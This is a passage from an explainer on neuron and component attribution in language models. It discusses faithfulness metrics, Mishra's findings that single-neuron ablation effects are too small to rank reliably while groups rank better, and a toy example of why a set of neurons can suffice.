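The benchmark averages faithfulness over sets of different sizes, and sets that all reproduced the full model's behaviour exactly would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that, on average, the reduced model favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a set leaves out components that work against that answer. Such a set is useful for controlling the model, but it isn't a faithful account of how the full model reaches its answer. The *Matryoshka Attribution* paper acknowledges that the metric is unbounded and adds one that counts how often the correct answer stays ahead,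 with more weight on small sets. The method also did well on that metric.

### Single neurons and groups of neurons

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested whether single neurons can be ranked at all, using small reasoning models on grade-school maths problems. The smallest models have 1.5 billion parameters, and the one Mishra describes has 250,880 feed-forward neurons. Mishra ablated feed-forward neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting a correct written solution.

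The median effect of removing a single neuron was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce. To check whether the rankings were reproducible, Mishra computed them on two separate halves of the examples and correlated the results. For single neurons, the correlation was 0.059. Mishra also removed neurons in groups and ranked the groups. The correlation was −0.366 for groups of 3 neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100, and it was above 0.8 for larger groups.

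The effects of removing neurons one at a time also failed to predict the effect of removing them together. Across 50 groups of 100 neurons, removing the whole group made the model worse in 90% of cases, but the individual effects added up to an improvement in all 50. The group effect was typically about a tenth the size of that sum.

Mishra's explanation for this, cancellation between neurons, is doubtful. If positive and negative effects simply cancelled, their sum would be small but would still match the group effect. A mismatch requires interactions between neurons or measurement errors. All 50 sums were negative, which suggests a shared error. If every single-neuron measurement were too low by 0.00002, a fifth of the rounding level, each sum would be too low by 0.002. The result is good evidence that these single effects are too small to measure this way, but weaker evidence about how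 neurons interact.

Even for units larger than neurons, a ranking can be poor if it measures effects on the wrong output. Mishra also ranked attention heads by their effect on the final answer. This gave almost no signal, because the model had usually stated the answer in its reasoning and only had to repeat it. In the two smallest models, pruning heads by this ranking left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than pruning them by their effect on the reasoning. The results for two larger models were inconclusive.

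### How a set can be enough when single scores are unreliable

Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the lead of the correct answer, and everything else in the model subtracts 4. The lead is 6. Removing any one neuron leaves a lead of 5, so the answer stays the same. Removing all ten gives −4, and the model gets the answer wrong. If we measure influence by whether removing a single neuron changes the answer, each of the ten scores zero even though together they determine the answer.

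A noisy ranking can still identify this set. Two rankings may disagree completely about the order of the ten neurons, but if both place them above all the others, ablating the top ten gives the same result for both. Ranking errors affect the result only when they move a neuron across the cut-off. A successful test of a set is therefore little evidence that the neuron ranked first matters more than the one ranked tenth.

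More than one set of neurons can also be enough to preserve the correct answer. In the example, any five of the ten neurons keep that answer ahead by 1 if the rest of the model stays the same. Two methods could each select five neurons, with no overlap, and both sets would pass the test. The rows that Eswar and colleagues identified with two attribution methods may be an example of this, as may the separate subsets of knowledge neurons for one fact.

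Mishra's results are also compatible with the 200 neurons for verb agreement. The median effect was below the rounding level, but a few hundred neurons out of hundreds of thousands could have much larger effects without changing the median. The outputs also differ. A choice between "have" and "has" may depend on a few neurons that track grammatical number, whereas the loss on a long solution averages over many predictions, so a neuron that matters for only one of them will hardly affect it.
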